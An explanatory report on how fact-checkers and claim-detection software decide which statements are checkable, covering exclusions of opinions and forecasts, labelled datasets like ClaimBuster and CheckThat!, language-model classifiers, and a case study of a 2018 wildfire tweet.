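# Checkworthiness in Fact-Checking: Why Reasoning and Predictions Are Left Out, and What That Means for Overseeing AI

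## What do fact-checkers mean by a claim that can be checked?

Fact-checking means comparing a statement with evidence to find out whether it is true. Journalists use the word for two jobs. In the older one, a checker confirms the names, figures and quotations in a colleague's article before publication and sends back anything that fails the check. In the other, a journalist researches a public statement by a politician, a campaign group or an anonymous social media account, and publishes a finding on how accurate it is.

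Public fact-checking took its present form in the United States in the 2000s. FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, began in 2003. PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column followed in 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*. Full Fact, a British charity, launched in 2010. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*).

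Fact-checkers cannot check every statement, and evidence cannot settle some of them, so they first choose which ones to check. Researchers call the quality that makes a statement worth checking its "checkworthiness". Fact-checkers exclude opinions and often predictions, and they treat statements about causes, or about what the facts mean, inconsistently. The public gets no finding on the statements they exclude, even when much of a speaker's argument depends on them.

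FactCheck.org checks both politicians' claims and its own articles, but it starts from a narrower set of statements when checking politicians. Its staff look through politicians' transcripts for "statements based on facts" (FactCheck.org, 2025, *Our Process*). Before FactCheck.org publishes an article, an internal checker reads it word by word and must confirm each conclusion the writer draws as well as each fact, so this check includes the writer's reasoning.

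### From transcript to verdict

As US Secretary of Homeland Security, Kirstjen Nielsen claimed that the country stops "between 1,500 and 1,700 people a day, trying to cross illegally". *Our Methodology*, the published rules of the US fact-checking site Check Your Fact, uses her claim as an example. Most fact-checking organisations put a claim like hers through much the same stages.

Before fact-checkers can check a claim, they have to notice it. Check Your Fact's writers watch the Sunday talk shows and keep separate social media feeds for Republican and Democratic members of Congress. They also search transcripts for words such as "billion" and "percent", because suspect claims often contain a statistic. FactCheck.org's staff review nearly all of the president's remarks. At Full Fact, one person follows politicians through the morning's broadcast interviews while colleagues take turns monitoring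 newspapers and social media. The charity also uses software to find repeats of claims it has already checked (Full Fact, 2025).

A Check Your Fact writer then does some quick research and pitches the claim to an editor, who approves it if it is "cleanly worded," "can be clearly established or rebutted," and is timely or interesting to readers.

The writer then asks the speaker for evidence. This is the first item in *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022), and both PolitiFact and FactCheck.org place the burden of proof on whoever made the claim. If the evidence supports the claim, FactCheck.org drops the matter, because its stated mission concerns false and misleading claims. Readers therefore never learn which statements its staff doubted and then found to be supported.

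If the evidence falls short, fact-checkers start researching. Holan, then writing for PolitiFact, lists earlier fact-checks, ordinary and advanced searches, subscription databases, books, and experts as resources. She advises asking experts to name someone respected who disagrees with them. FactCheck.org prefers primary sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment figures.

The last step is the verdict, the rating a fact-checker gives a claim. Nielsen's figure was right only if it included people whom officers had turned away at official ports of entry, who were seeking admission by the legal route. Her claim depended on the word "illegally", so Check Your Fact rated it False. That verdict depended as much on the site's choice to rate claims on whether they are "literally correct" as on the border statistics.

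Another organisation might have ruled differently on similar evidence. Brooks Jackson, a former director of FactCheck.org quoted by Ballotpedia, gave the example of a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% called themselves conservative, which was more than chose moderate (35%) or liberal (21%) but well short of a majority. PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly True and later changed the rating to Half True. Jackson would have said it was false and then explained what the senator had got right. He thought ratings were subjective, and FactCheck.org does not use them. Full Fact does not use them either, explaining in its *Frequently asked questions* that they can be "reductive".

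### Checkable and check-worthy

A *checkable* claim is one that available evidence could show to be true or false. A *check-worthy* claim is also important or doubtful enough to be worth checking. "The minister was born on a Tuesday" is checkable but usually not check-worthy.

The published rules mix whether a claim can be checked with whether it is worth checking. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists five questions that PolitiFact's staff ask of a statement. The first is whether the statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable." The other four are whether it leaves a misleading impression, whether it is significant, whether other people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would hear it and wonder if it is true. PolitiFact also picks statements that are newsworthy.

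Other organisations weigh similar factors but emphasise different ones. Full Fact gives considerable weight to harm and repetition. Well over 50 times, its staff have seen people confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, which makes the error worth correcting again. It also gives a prime minister's claim on national radio priority over a councillor's on local radio. FactCheck.org tries to spend equal time on Republicans and Democrats. The heads of the three large US operations told Haas, in *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*, that they give less priority to claims an average person would immediately recognise as false.

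Doubt is hard to use as a criterion because it varies from one listener to another. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, looked for "checkworthiness" in five large English dictionaries and found it in none. They also found no shared definition among fact-checking organisations. They cite a project in which people labelled sentences from past US presidential debates and marked recent candidates' claims as check-worthy more often than earlier candidates' claims. They concluded that checkworthiness depends on time, place and context, and doubted that such a subjective criterion makes a good filter for software.

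Checkability seems more clear-cut than that, because it is supposed to depend on the statement and the evidence, regardless of the audience. But the rules do little to define its limits.

### What the published rules exclude

Every organisation in the table sets opinions aside. The table gives each one's wording and the verdicts it uses. The Washington Post's rules are no longer in use, because the paper dropped its fact-checking column after the column's writer, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025. The last row, an exception to the general pattern, covers the Observatory, a fact-checking project at the University of Wisconsin's journalism school, which sets out its rules in *How We Observe*.

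| Organisation | On opinions | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adair, for PolitiFact | "We don't check opinions" | True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire |
| FactCheck.org, in *Our Process* | Looks for "statements based on facts" | None; the article explains the finding |
| Washington Post Fact Checker, in Ballotpedia | "not an opinion-checking operation" | One to four Pinocchios; a Geppetto check mark for true claims |
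| Full Fact | "we can't fact check those" | None; a written conclusion |
| Check Your Fact | "We cannot fact-check opinions" | True, False, Misleading, Unsubstantiated |
| The Observatory | Rates them Unobservable | Verified, Mostly True, Mostly False, False, Unobservable |

Telling an opinion from a fact is harder than the table suggests. "A lot of claims often have a flavor of opinion," Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Haas, who counted Donald Trump's use of the phrase "witch hunt" as opinion. Yet Adair checked Rick Perry's statement, in a January 2012 Republican debate, that Barack Obama "is a socialist" for PolitiFact, and the verdict was Pants on Fire. Treating the two differently assumes that "socialist" has a meaning definite enough to test and "witch hunt" does not. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the rule against checking opinions.

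Fact-checkers' written rules hardly mention predictions. PolitiFact's five questions do not mention them, and neither do the descriptions FactCheck.org and Full Fact give of their processes. The rule against checking them comes up when fact-checkers talk about their work. "Opinions don't work. Neither do predictions," Haas wrote after interviewing the heads of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post's column around the 2018 midterm elections. In practice, these organisations are less consistent when a politician makes a forecast.

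PolitiFact's rules on misleading impressions have changed in substance. The 2013 version of its test includes the question "Is the statement leaving a particular impression that may be misleading?" This directs the checker to what an audience will come away believing, which can be false even when each word is accurate. In *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, the question has become "Does the statement seem misleading or sound wrong?" That version dates from after the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, became PolitiFact's direct owner in 2018. Its wording is more about whether a statement arouses suspicion. The 2013 ratings also cover misleading impressions, since they define a Mostly False statement as one that has some truth in it but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression".

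Full Fact's *How we fact check* goes further than any of the US rules. Full Fact checks both a claim's evidence and its "underlying assumption", because people can use correct information to make a misleading point. Kessler's Two Pinocchios covered politicians who create a false impression "by playing with words". Check Your Fact has a verdict called Misleading, but defines it as some true information mixed with factual inaccuracies. Read strictly, that definition leaves no verdict for a statement that is entirely accurate but still misleading.

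The Observatory departs from the others more openly. It lists "Interpretations" among the kinds of statement it wants to check, and its example is "If we pass this bill, our children will no longer learn cursive in school." The label is a little odd, because an interpretation is usually a statement of what facts mean or how people should judge them, which others can dispute while accepting the facts. The cursive sentence is a conditional prediction. It can be checked, at least in part, since a reporter can read the bill and see whether it affects the school curriculum. The Observatory's Unobservable rating covers, among other things, "an uncheckable forecast about the future", which implies that other forecasts can be checked. Nobody else in the table makes that distinction in writing.

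The bodies that certify fact-checkers don't specify which claims can be checked either. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which Poynter hosts, assesses applicants against 31 criteria. One of them, in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, requires members to tell readers "what isn't fact-checkable". The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has the same requirement in its *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* (2022).

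### Reasons for the limits

The simplest reason fact-checkers leave out predictions is that evidence has to exist at the time of the check. Holan told a summit of fact-checkers in London that nobody can check a prediction because a prediction is not a fact, though journalists can check the information behind it, according to the Journalism.co.uk write-up, *8 tips for fact checking from politifact*. PolitiFact's editors rule on the information available when the speaker made the statement, which can't include how a forecast turned out. PolitiFact tracks campaign promises on a separate meter, and its staff wait to see what the politician does.

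This is a good reason not to rate forecasts on their outcomes, but it doesn't explain why fact-checkers would leave out an *inference*, the step from stated facts to a conclusion. A checker can examine right away whether a conclusion follows from the facts a speaker has given.

The second consideration is neutrality. IFCN members may not "advocate or take policy positions on the issues they fact-check", and Full Fact, as a charity, has a legal duty of impartiality. A checker who rated "this tax is unfair" False would be taking a side on the tax. This argument is strongest for value judgements like that one and weakens as statements depend more on evidence. "This tax will cost jobs" is somewhere in the middle, because economists can study it but any verdict will please one party.

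Both networks also require members to give their sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the work. Full Fact's answer to the question of who checks its facts is "You do." Anyone can follow a link to an official table and find the number. A judgment about whether an argument is good is harder to replicate, so the requirement favours claims that a document can settle.

But a good part of fact-checking already fails that standard. At PolitiFact, a panel of at least three editors decides the rating. According to Ballotpedia, Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, reported that most took 10 to 15 minutes, that some disagreements ran to hours, and that the editors once had to replace a panellist who could not decide. Kessler worked to a "reasonable man" standard and preferred his own judgement to that of experts. A reader can look up the same facts but cannot repeat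 the deliberation that led to a rating of Half True or three Pinocchios. So fact-checkers use a fair amount of judgement to reach a verdict, but are warier of judging a speaker's reasoning.

### The same problem with AI answers

People now ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, and the answers usually mix facts, inferences and forecasts. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully judge unaided. One candidate is *fact verification*, which means judging a text by looking up the factual claims in it. Looking something up takes much less expertise than weighing an argument. Suppose an AI system recommends that a town close one of its schools, citing enrolment figures and repair costs and forecasting that the pupils will do as well elsewhere. A councillor with no background in education can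 confirm the enrolment and the repair costs in an hour or two. But the councillor's vote depends on whether those figures justify closing the school and whether the forecast is any good, which fact-checkers tend not to assess.

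## How do claim-detection programs decide which sentences to pass on?

A US presidential debate has about a thousand sentences, and a fact-checker takes about a day to research and write up one claim. Software can take over the part of the job called *claim detection*. A program flags the sentences that contain a checkable or check-worthy claim, and fact-checkers read those.

Developers train these programs on sentences that people have labelled, so someone has to tell the labellers what counts as a claim. Fact-checkers' published rules give little guidance on forecasts and statements about causes. If a labelling guide gives equally little, the labellers have to decide for themselves whether each such sentence counts as a claim.

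Two measures describe how well a program does. *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that the labellers marked as claims. *Recall* is the share of the labellers' claims that the program flags. Low recall does more harm, because a fact-checker can ignore a sentence flagged by mistake but may never see one that the program left out.

### ClaimBuster

A team led from the University of Texas at Arlington began building ClaimBuster in December 2014. It became one of the best-known claim-detection programs, and later researchers have borrowed its labels and its data. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, described the system in 2017. They paid people, mostly students, to read sentences spoken by candidates in presidential debates since 1960 and to give each sentence one of three labels:

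- *Non-factual*: opinions, beliefs and many questions, such as "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- *Unimportant factual*: true-or-false statements that the public would not care to have checked, such as "Next Tuesday is Election day."
- *Check-worthy factual*: claims whose truth the public would want to know, such as "He voted against the first Gulf War."

By 2017 the labellers had settled on labels for 20,617 sentences, marking 13,671 (66%) non-factual, 2,097 (10%) unimportant and 4,849 (24%) check-worthy. In *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) released the final dataset to other researchers, with 23,533 sentences and much the same split.

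To screen out careless labellers, the team had three experts agree on labels for 1,032 sentences and mixed these in with the rest, at a rate of about one in ten. A labeller scored −0.2 for matching the experts on one of these sentences, 2.5 for confusing non-factual with check-worthy in either direction, and 0.7 for any other mistake. Only labels from people whose average score was zero or lower counted towards a sentence's final label.

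A labeller needed more than twelve correct answers to make up for confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one, but only three or four to make up for a lesser mistake. Labellers could still qualify if they made the more serious mistake on up to about 7% of the screening sentences and no other mistakes, or if they made only lesser mistakes, on up to about 22%.

The weights score the labellers, but they also affect what the program learns. It would not learn from anyone who regularly disagreed with the experts about whether some kind of sentence was factual. Allein and Moens point out that this fits poorly with ClaimBuster's definition. The definition is based on what the general public wants to know, but the screening favours labellers who agree with three experts.

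The program that learned from these labels was a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Here the groups were check-worthy sentences and everything else. Hassan and colleagues turned a sentence's position relative to the boundary into a probability, which is the ClaimBuster score:

score(x) = P(class = check-worthy | x)

The score is the probability that sentence x is check-worthy, given its features. A fact-checker can sort a transcript by score and start at the top. In tests on past debates, the program's precision for check-worthy sentences was 72% and its recall 67%. Labellers judged all of the 25 highest-scoring sentences check-worthy, along with 68% of the top 500.

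The most useful feature for separating the labels was a past-tense verb. The next was a number, which appeared in 45% of the check-worthy sentences and only 6% of the non-factual ones. Forecasts rarely need a past-tense verb, and many contain no number, so it seems likely that the program scored them low, though Hassan and colleagues do not say how it did on them.

The labels treat statements about the future inconsistently. The labellers' required training classes "I'm simply not going to do that" as non-factual because the speaker is making a promise or talking about a future plan. Yet the dataset marks Ross Perot's warning that the North American Free Trade Agreement would produce "a giant sucking sound of jobs being pulled out of this country" as check-worthy.

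Labellers could skip any sentence they felt unsure about, and the trusted labellers skipped no sentence more often than Perot's. The five most-skipped sentences also included one about bank regulations that had not yet taken effect and one that blamed federal regulators for making a recession worse. The labellers eventually marked both check-worthy. All three sentences are long, though, and labellers generally skipped longer sentences more often, so content may not fully explain the skips.

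Causal claims have the same problem. One of the dataset's illustrative examples of a non-factual sentence is a candidate's remark that raising taxes would be the worst thing to do in the economic climate of the time. The remark is phrased as an opinion, but it rests on a prediction about how a tax rise would affect the economy, which economists could help assess.

### Full Fact's seven categories

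Full Fact wanted a program that would find checkable claims and leave its staff to judge their importance. During the 2015 UK election, its volunteers had defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", which proved too loose. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) replaced this definition with seven categories, and labellers had to put each sentence in exactly one. For each category, the table gives an example, whether the final scheme counts the category as a claim, how many sentences a majority of labellers put there, and the recall of a program trained to tell the seven apart.

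| Category | Example | Claim? | Sentences | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the past or present | "1 in 4 wait longer than 6 weeks to be seen by a doctor." | Yes | 403 | 0.79 |
| Prediction | "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019." | Yes | 181 | 0.27 |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | Yes | 107 | 0.13 |
| Current laws or rules of operation | A statement of how many children one adult may look after in the UK | Yes | 78 | 0.04 |
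| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | No | 124 | 0.39 |
| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote." | No | 952 | 0.55 |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | No | 2,235 | 0.90 |

Full Fact recruited the labellers, 80 volunteers, through its newsletter. They supplied 28,100 labels for 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of four British political TV programmes. Their agreement across the seven categories was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Most of the disagreement was over whether a sentence was some "other" type of claim or no claim at all.

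A program that flags sentences needs only two categories, claim and non-claim, and the researchers tried two ways of defining them. The first counted only quantities as claims, treated causal claims, laws and "other" claims as non-claims, and left predictions and personal experience out of the calculation. It gave an alpha of 0.70. The second counted quantities, causal claims, laws and predictions as claims and everything else as non-claims, and alpha fell to 0.53.

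Full Fact's fact-checkers preferred the version with lower agreement because they cared more about missing fewer claims. Their labels would have been much more consistent if they had defined a claim as a sentence with a number in it. The agreement score of 0.70 is partly due to the removal of sentences that were hard to label, so it does not show that labellers can agree on whether a forecast is a claim.

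The volunteers' disagreements show that the wider definition is harder to apply because people can mostly tell when a sentence states a quantity but are much less sure when it states a cause. The label "correlation or causation" was involved in 277 disagreements, and a majority settled on it for only 107 sentences. The quantity label was involved in 243 disagreements, and a majority settled on it for 403 sentences.

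Konstantinovskiy and colleagues then trained a program on the labels, adding 794 claims from Full Fact's own database. It separated claims from non-claims well, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.80, and outperformed their rebuilt version of ClaimBuster. But when they trained it to name the category, it found 79% of the quantities, 27% of the predictions and 13% of the causal claims, even though the scheme Full Fact had chosen counted predictions and causal claims as claims.

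There are two reasons for caution about those figures. The program had few examples of the rare categories to learn from, with 107 causal claims against 2,235 sentences that were not claims, and the researchers expected more examples to help. The figures also come from the seven-way program, while Full Fact's fact-checkers used the two-way one. If the seven-way program labels a causal claim as a quantity, it has the category wrong but has still found a claim.

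That second point probably doesn't help many of them, since the program's mistakes tended to land in "not a claim" and "other", which both count as non-claims. The researchers did not break down the two-way program's recall by category, and little can be inferred about the rare categories from the overall figure of 0.80. Causal claims made up about one in seven of the TV sentences in the four categories that count as claims. A program could miss all of them and still have a recall of 0.86 on those sentences if it caught all the others.

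The program's choices affect what fact-checkers read. Full Fact put the program into a tool that shows live TV transcripts with the detected claims in bold. In four live sessions that researchers analysed, it caught every claim that staff highlighted by hand. Some staff began to skim only the bold sentences on subjects outside their specialism. One said, "I no longer have to read the whole transcript, just the highlighted bits." Full Fact still assigned people to watch or read the whole programme.

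### Labels copied from published fact-checks

Employing labellers is slow. If fact-checkers have already worked through a debate, a researcher can instead mark every sentence they checked as check-worthy and every other sentence as not. CheckThat!, a recurring competition in which research groups test their programs on the same data, labelled its 2018 and 2019 data this way, using FactCheck.org's articles. In the 2018 data, which covers debates and speeches by Donald Trump, only 282 of 8,946 sentences (about 3%) are marked check-worthy, compared with 24% in ClaimBuster's debates.

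Much of the gap comes from FactCheck.org's editorial practice. Allein and Moens note that it publishes nothing on claims that turn out to be supported, so those claims go into the data as not check-worthy, even though its staff doubted them enough to pursue them. The program then learns to treat such claims like "thank you" and "good evening". The organisers also labelled a whole sentence check-worthy when FactCheck.org had commented on only part of it, and when a comment ran across several sentences, they labelled them all.

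The labels can also reflect which speakers fact-checkers choose to check. Trump spoke 44% of the sentences in the 2019 data but 69% of the check-worthy ones. He may have made more claims that needed checking, or FactCheck.org may have given him more attention, and the labels don't show which. Other researchers pooled the choices of nine organisations to reduce the influence of any one organisation's preferences, but the nine rarely picked the same sentences. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues add that a fact-checker who annotates a debate transcript usually marks a repeated claim only once, so identical claims can get opposite labels.

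Because the labels record what editors did, they include forecasts whenever an editor found one interesting. Allein and Moens quote a passage labeled check-worthy from the first 2016 presidential debate, in which Hillary Clinton said that, according to independent experts, her opponent's tax plan would lose 3.5 million jobs and hers would bring 10 million new ones. They call these statements speculations, but note that a checker can find out whether the experts really said so. Trump's sweeping causal claim "So everyone knows that walls work" is also labeled check-worthy.

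Programs did poorly on these labels. The leading entries that Allein and Moens list scored between 0.12 and 0.17 on the usual measure, mean average precision, which would be 1 if a program ranked every check-worthy sentence above all the others. The programs were weak by today's standards, which must explain some of this, but they also had to predict, from the words alone, which sentences an editor had doubted and the speaker had then failed to back up.

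### CheckThat!'s written rules

The 2022 edition of CheckThat! used tweets about COVID-19 that people had labelled using written guidelines. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) summarises the definition. A factual claim is a sentence that asserts something is true and can be verified with factual information such as statistics, specific examples or personal testimony. Labellers judged separately whether a professional fact-checker should look at the claim, which ruled out jokes and trivial or uninteresting claims. Personal testimony therefore counts under these rules, whereas Full Fact excludes personal experience because the public cannot check it.

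The guidelines also count a "verifiable prediction" as a factual claim, along with any statement about a cause that makes the causal link explicit. "The vaccine caused the outbreak" would qualify, but "And that is why the wards are full" would not, because it leaves out the cause.

The next table applies the three sets of written rules to five invented sentences. It marks the cases the rules do not settle.

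| Sentence | ClaimBuster | Full Fact | CheckThat! 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic: "Unemployment stands at 5%." | Check-worthy | Claim (quantity) | Claim |
| Causal claim: "Last year's tax cut brought unemployment down." | Probably check-worthy; no rule on causes | Claim (causation) | Claim, because the cause is explicit |
| Forecast: "Unemployment will fall to 4% by 2030." | Unclear; the examples point both ways | Claim (prediction) | Claim, if the labeller thinks it verifiable |
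| Attributed forecast: "The central bank says unemployment will fall to 4% by 2030." | Probably check-worthy | Claim (prediction) | Claim |
| Opinion: "The tax cut was unfair." | Non-factual | Not a claim | Not a claim |

The schemes agree about the statistic and the opinion. For the forecast, CheckThat!'s rule depends on what "verifiable" means. If it means that somebody will be able to check the forecast in 2030, almost any forecast with a date and a number qualifies, although a fact-checker can do nothing with it today. If it means that evidence available now bears on the forecast, the labeller needs to know some economics.

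Attributing the forecast to the central bank makes it easier to accept as a claim to check, because a checker can look up whether the bank said it. Full Fact's own example of a prediction also reports a forecast by a named source, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research body. But confirming that the bank made the forecast doesn't show whether the forecast is any good.

All three schemes also label sentences one at a time, so they can miss an unstated inference. Suppose a minister says, "We cut taxes last year. Unemployment has fallen to 5%." Each sentence is a checkable claim, and a program should flag both. But the minister has also invited the audience to conclude that the tax cut lowered unemployment, and a labeller can't mark that conclusion because no sentence states it.

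### Newer datasets and language models

Researchers can skip the training step by pasting the labelling guidelines into a large language model's prompt and asking the model to apply them. Majer and Šnajder tested this on five datasets with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, using prompts that ranged from a bare question to the full guidelines with examples. They report F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1.

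With the full guidelines, GPT-4 Turbo reached an F1 of 0.93 for check-worthiness on a ClaimBuster test set, but its best on the COVID-19 tweets was 0.58. More detail in the prompt improved results on ClaimBuster but worsened them on a set of companies' environmental claims. The researchers warn that the GPT models may have been trained on the ClaimBuster data. BERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, narrowly beat the larger models on every dataset except the tweets.

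In the error analysis, only one ClaimBuster sentence was misclassified by all three models at every level of guidance. In it, a candidate called for an end to "a failed policy which has actually increased Cuban and Soviet influence". The experts had labelled it not check-worthy, but the models kept flagging it. The models were arguably right, because the sentence claims that a policy had a particular effect.

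In a dataset of governors' speeches, the labellers counted "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as a verifiable claim, but none of the models did. By the standard in ClaimBuster's training material, it would not have counted either.

Simply filtering out opinions is a poor way to find check-worthy sentences. Hassan and colleagues ran software that separates subjective from objective sentences over their 1,032 screening sentences. It classed 574 of the 731 non-factual sentences as objective, and 44 of the 238 check-worthy ones as subjective. Fact-checkers also check many claims that sound like opinion. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort 61,514 claims that fact-checkers had published findings on, and it classed 60% of them as expressed as opinion. The researchers checked only 50 of those classifications by hand and agreed with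 48, so the exact share is uncertain, but a filter that dropped opinion-like wording would have removed a large part of what fact-checkers publish.

Recent datasets borrow heavily from the older schemes. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) labels 4,987 sentences from Israel's parliament. It uses three labels modelled on ClaimBuster's and adds Full Fact's categories, plus one for sentences in the *irrealis* mood, which covers wishes, hypotheticals and the like. Three linguists agreed moderately on the check-worthiness label, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa also corrects for chance agreement and is interpreted like alpha).

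On a small test set of 56 sentences, GPT-4 matched the linguists' majority label 61% of the time and GPT-4o 59%, and both needed worked examples in the prompt to reach those scores. Hebrew models trained on the labelled sentences reached 77% to 79%. Newer language models might close that gap. Of the recent datasets, this one is the best suited to showing how programs handle causes and forecasts, because every claim in it is labelled by type. But the researchers have so far trained and tested programs only on the overall check-worthiness label.

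*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) contains 123,722 samples in 16 languages. It defines a claim as check-worthy if it is significant, controversial, influential or from a prominent source. The criteria don't include whether evidence could settle the claim, and none specifically addresses forecasts or claims about causes.

To fill out the data, the researchers labelled some sentences by source. They counted claims from fact-checking articles as check-worthy and sentences from Wikipedia as not check-worthy, because they treated Wikipedia as common knowledge. Models trained on the data were right about 92% of the time, compared with 79% for Nemotron-4 340B, the best language model without that training. The trained models reached 97% on formal text, which includes the Wikipedia sentences, and about 87% on informal text. A model might get part of the way to 97% just by learning to recognise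 an encyclopedia's style.

Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, applied ClaimBuster's three labels to 1,615 claims from messages on a white supremacist forum. Three expert labellers reached an alpha of 0.54, almost the same as that of Full Fact's volunteers. The researchers also tested 12 language models as labellers. The best, OLMo2-32B, matched the first human labeller on just under 60% of the claims.

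When the model and the human disagreed, or when the model's labels differed across three runs, a human judge chose a label without knowing which had come from the model. The judge sided with the human in 78% of the 754 disputed cases and with the model in 18%. Many of the messages contain arguments, which are divided in the data into premises and conclusions. The labellers judged each premise and conclusion separately, and the scheme has no label for whether the conclusion follows.

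*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, August 2026) contains the most explicit recent rule on forecasts. It publishes the prompt used to score claims for Factiverse, a commercial fact-checking service. The prompt lists predictions and speculation as not check-worthy, along with feelings and campaign slogans. It rates claims based on studies as "very highly check-worthy" and claims about a "broad policy mechanism" as highly check-worthy. A claim about how a policy works therefore scores high, but a forecast of what that policy will do should score near zero, even though it may rest on the same reasoning.

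With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.83 on ClaimBuster's sentences from the 2016 debates. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the scores for check-worthy and other sentences in proportion to their numbers. On the English data from CheckThat! 2024, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.86. The CheckThat! training set has 22,501 sentences, the same number that paid labellers worked through for ClaimBuster, so the two datasets probably overlap and the CheckThat! scores may not be a separate test.

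The company cannot afford to run models of that size on every sentence, so Amatya and colleagues correct the scores of small, cheap models instead. For each new sentence they find the k most similar sentences that people have already labelled, see how far off the model was on those, and shift the new score by the average error:

corrected score = model's score + (1/k) × Σ (human label − model's score on that similar sentence)

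Human labelers mark a sentence 1 if it is check-worthy and 0 if it is not. If the model scored similar sentences 0.3 too high on average, the method subtracts 0.3 from the new sentence's score. The gains are large for weak models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, went from 0.57 to 0.76 on the 2016 debates when k was 10.

None of these four recent papers reports separately, in its main results, how well programs detect causal claims or predictions. An average of 0.84 could hide near-perfect detection of statistics and very poor detection of everything else, as the overall figures did in Full Fact's study.

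Amatya and colleagues print a few of the mistakes that their correction introduced, and these hint at a weakness. Gemma 3 4B had rightly flagged "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices", a claim about what drives prices, with a score of 0.70. The correction, with k at 3, lowered this to −0.03. The score for a candidate's sentence about protecting inner cities "because African-American communities are being decimated" fell from 0.80 to 0.07. Human labellers had marked both sentences check-worthy, but the corrected system would have filtered out both.

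## What do fact-checkers do with claims about causes and with interpretations?

Claim-detection programs often miss causal claims, but fact-checkers check them regularly, even though their published rules stress verifiable facts. Politicians spend much of their time taking credit and assigning blame, and a fact-checker who avoided causal claims would have to ignore most of that. Fact-checkers give interpretations less attention. When a speaker says what the facts mean or who has behaved badly, they tend to check the underlying facts and give no verdict on the rest.

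### One tweet, four kinds of statement

Two large wildfires broke out in California on 8 November 2018. The Camp Fire, in the north, killed at least 79 people, and the Woolsey Fire, outside Los Angeles, killed three. Two days after they began, President Trump tweeted that there was "no reason" for the fires "except that forest management is so poor". He added that "billions of dollars are given each year", blamed the loss of lives on "gross mismanagement of the forests", and ended with "Remedy now, or no more Fed payments!" The tweet contains a quantity, a causal claim, an evaluation and a threat. According to Haas, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post's Fact Checker all checked it.

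The quantity is the part of Trump's claim that public records come closest to settling. The US magazine Outside (2019) reported that California spent nearly $1.8 billion fighting wildfires in 2017, and that the federal government refunds up to 75% of firefighting costs for the largest fires. Even if every fire had qualified, the refund for 2017 would have been about $1.35 billion, slightly short of "billions". But Trump didn't say who gave the money or what it was for, and other federal spending might count, so a checker would have had to choose a meaning before looking anything up. Neither PolitiFact nor FactCheck.org addressed the figure.

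PolitiFact and FactCheck.org both concentrated on the causal claim. PolitiFact rated it False in *Trump’s overly simplistic and false claim on California’s wildfires* (Nichols, 2018). FactCheck.org also called it false, in *Trump Repeatedly Errs on California Wildfires*. FactCheck.org does not normally rate claims, but it attached a box to this article with the rating "False".

A reporter could look up some of the relevant facts. The Woolsey Fire burned chaparral, a shrubland with almost no trees to thin. Loggers had already worked the area of the Camp Fire, and two wildfires in 2008 had burned off much of the fuel. Winds in the recent fires reached nearly 60 miles per hour.

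Experts did not all agree on how much difference better forest management would have made. Erica Newman, an ecologist at the University of Arizona, told FactCheck.org that further thinning would probably have done nothing against the Camp Fire in such strong wind. She pointed to photographs of houses burned to ash beside intact trees, which suggest that the fire often spread from building to building. Chris Dicus, a professor of fire science at Cal Poly, thought more thinning or logging might have slowed the fire before it reached Paradise, though he too thought wind was the dominant factor. Jesse Miller, an ecologist at Stanford, told PolitiFact that climate change was by far the biggest factor. FactCheck.org was more cautious and wrote that nobody can tie climate change to a particular fire.

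These disagreements did not affect the main verdict, because Trump had said there was no other reason. One other important cause was enough to refute him, and every expert named at least one. FactCheck.org also rejected the weaker claim that forest management was "largely responsible". That conclusion depends more on the experts, because it requires weighing causes against each other. The Post's column agreed with the other two that the blame was misplaced and the statement oversimplified. Haas reports that all the fact-checkers had consulted experts.

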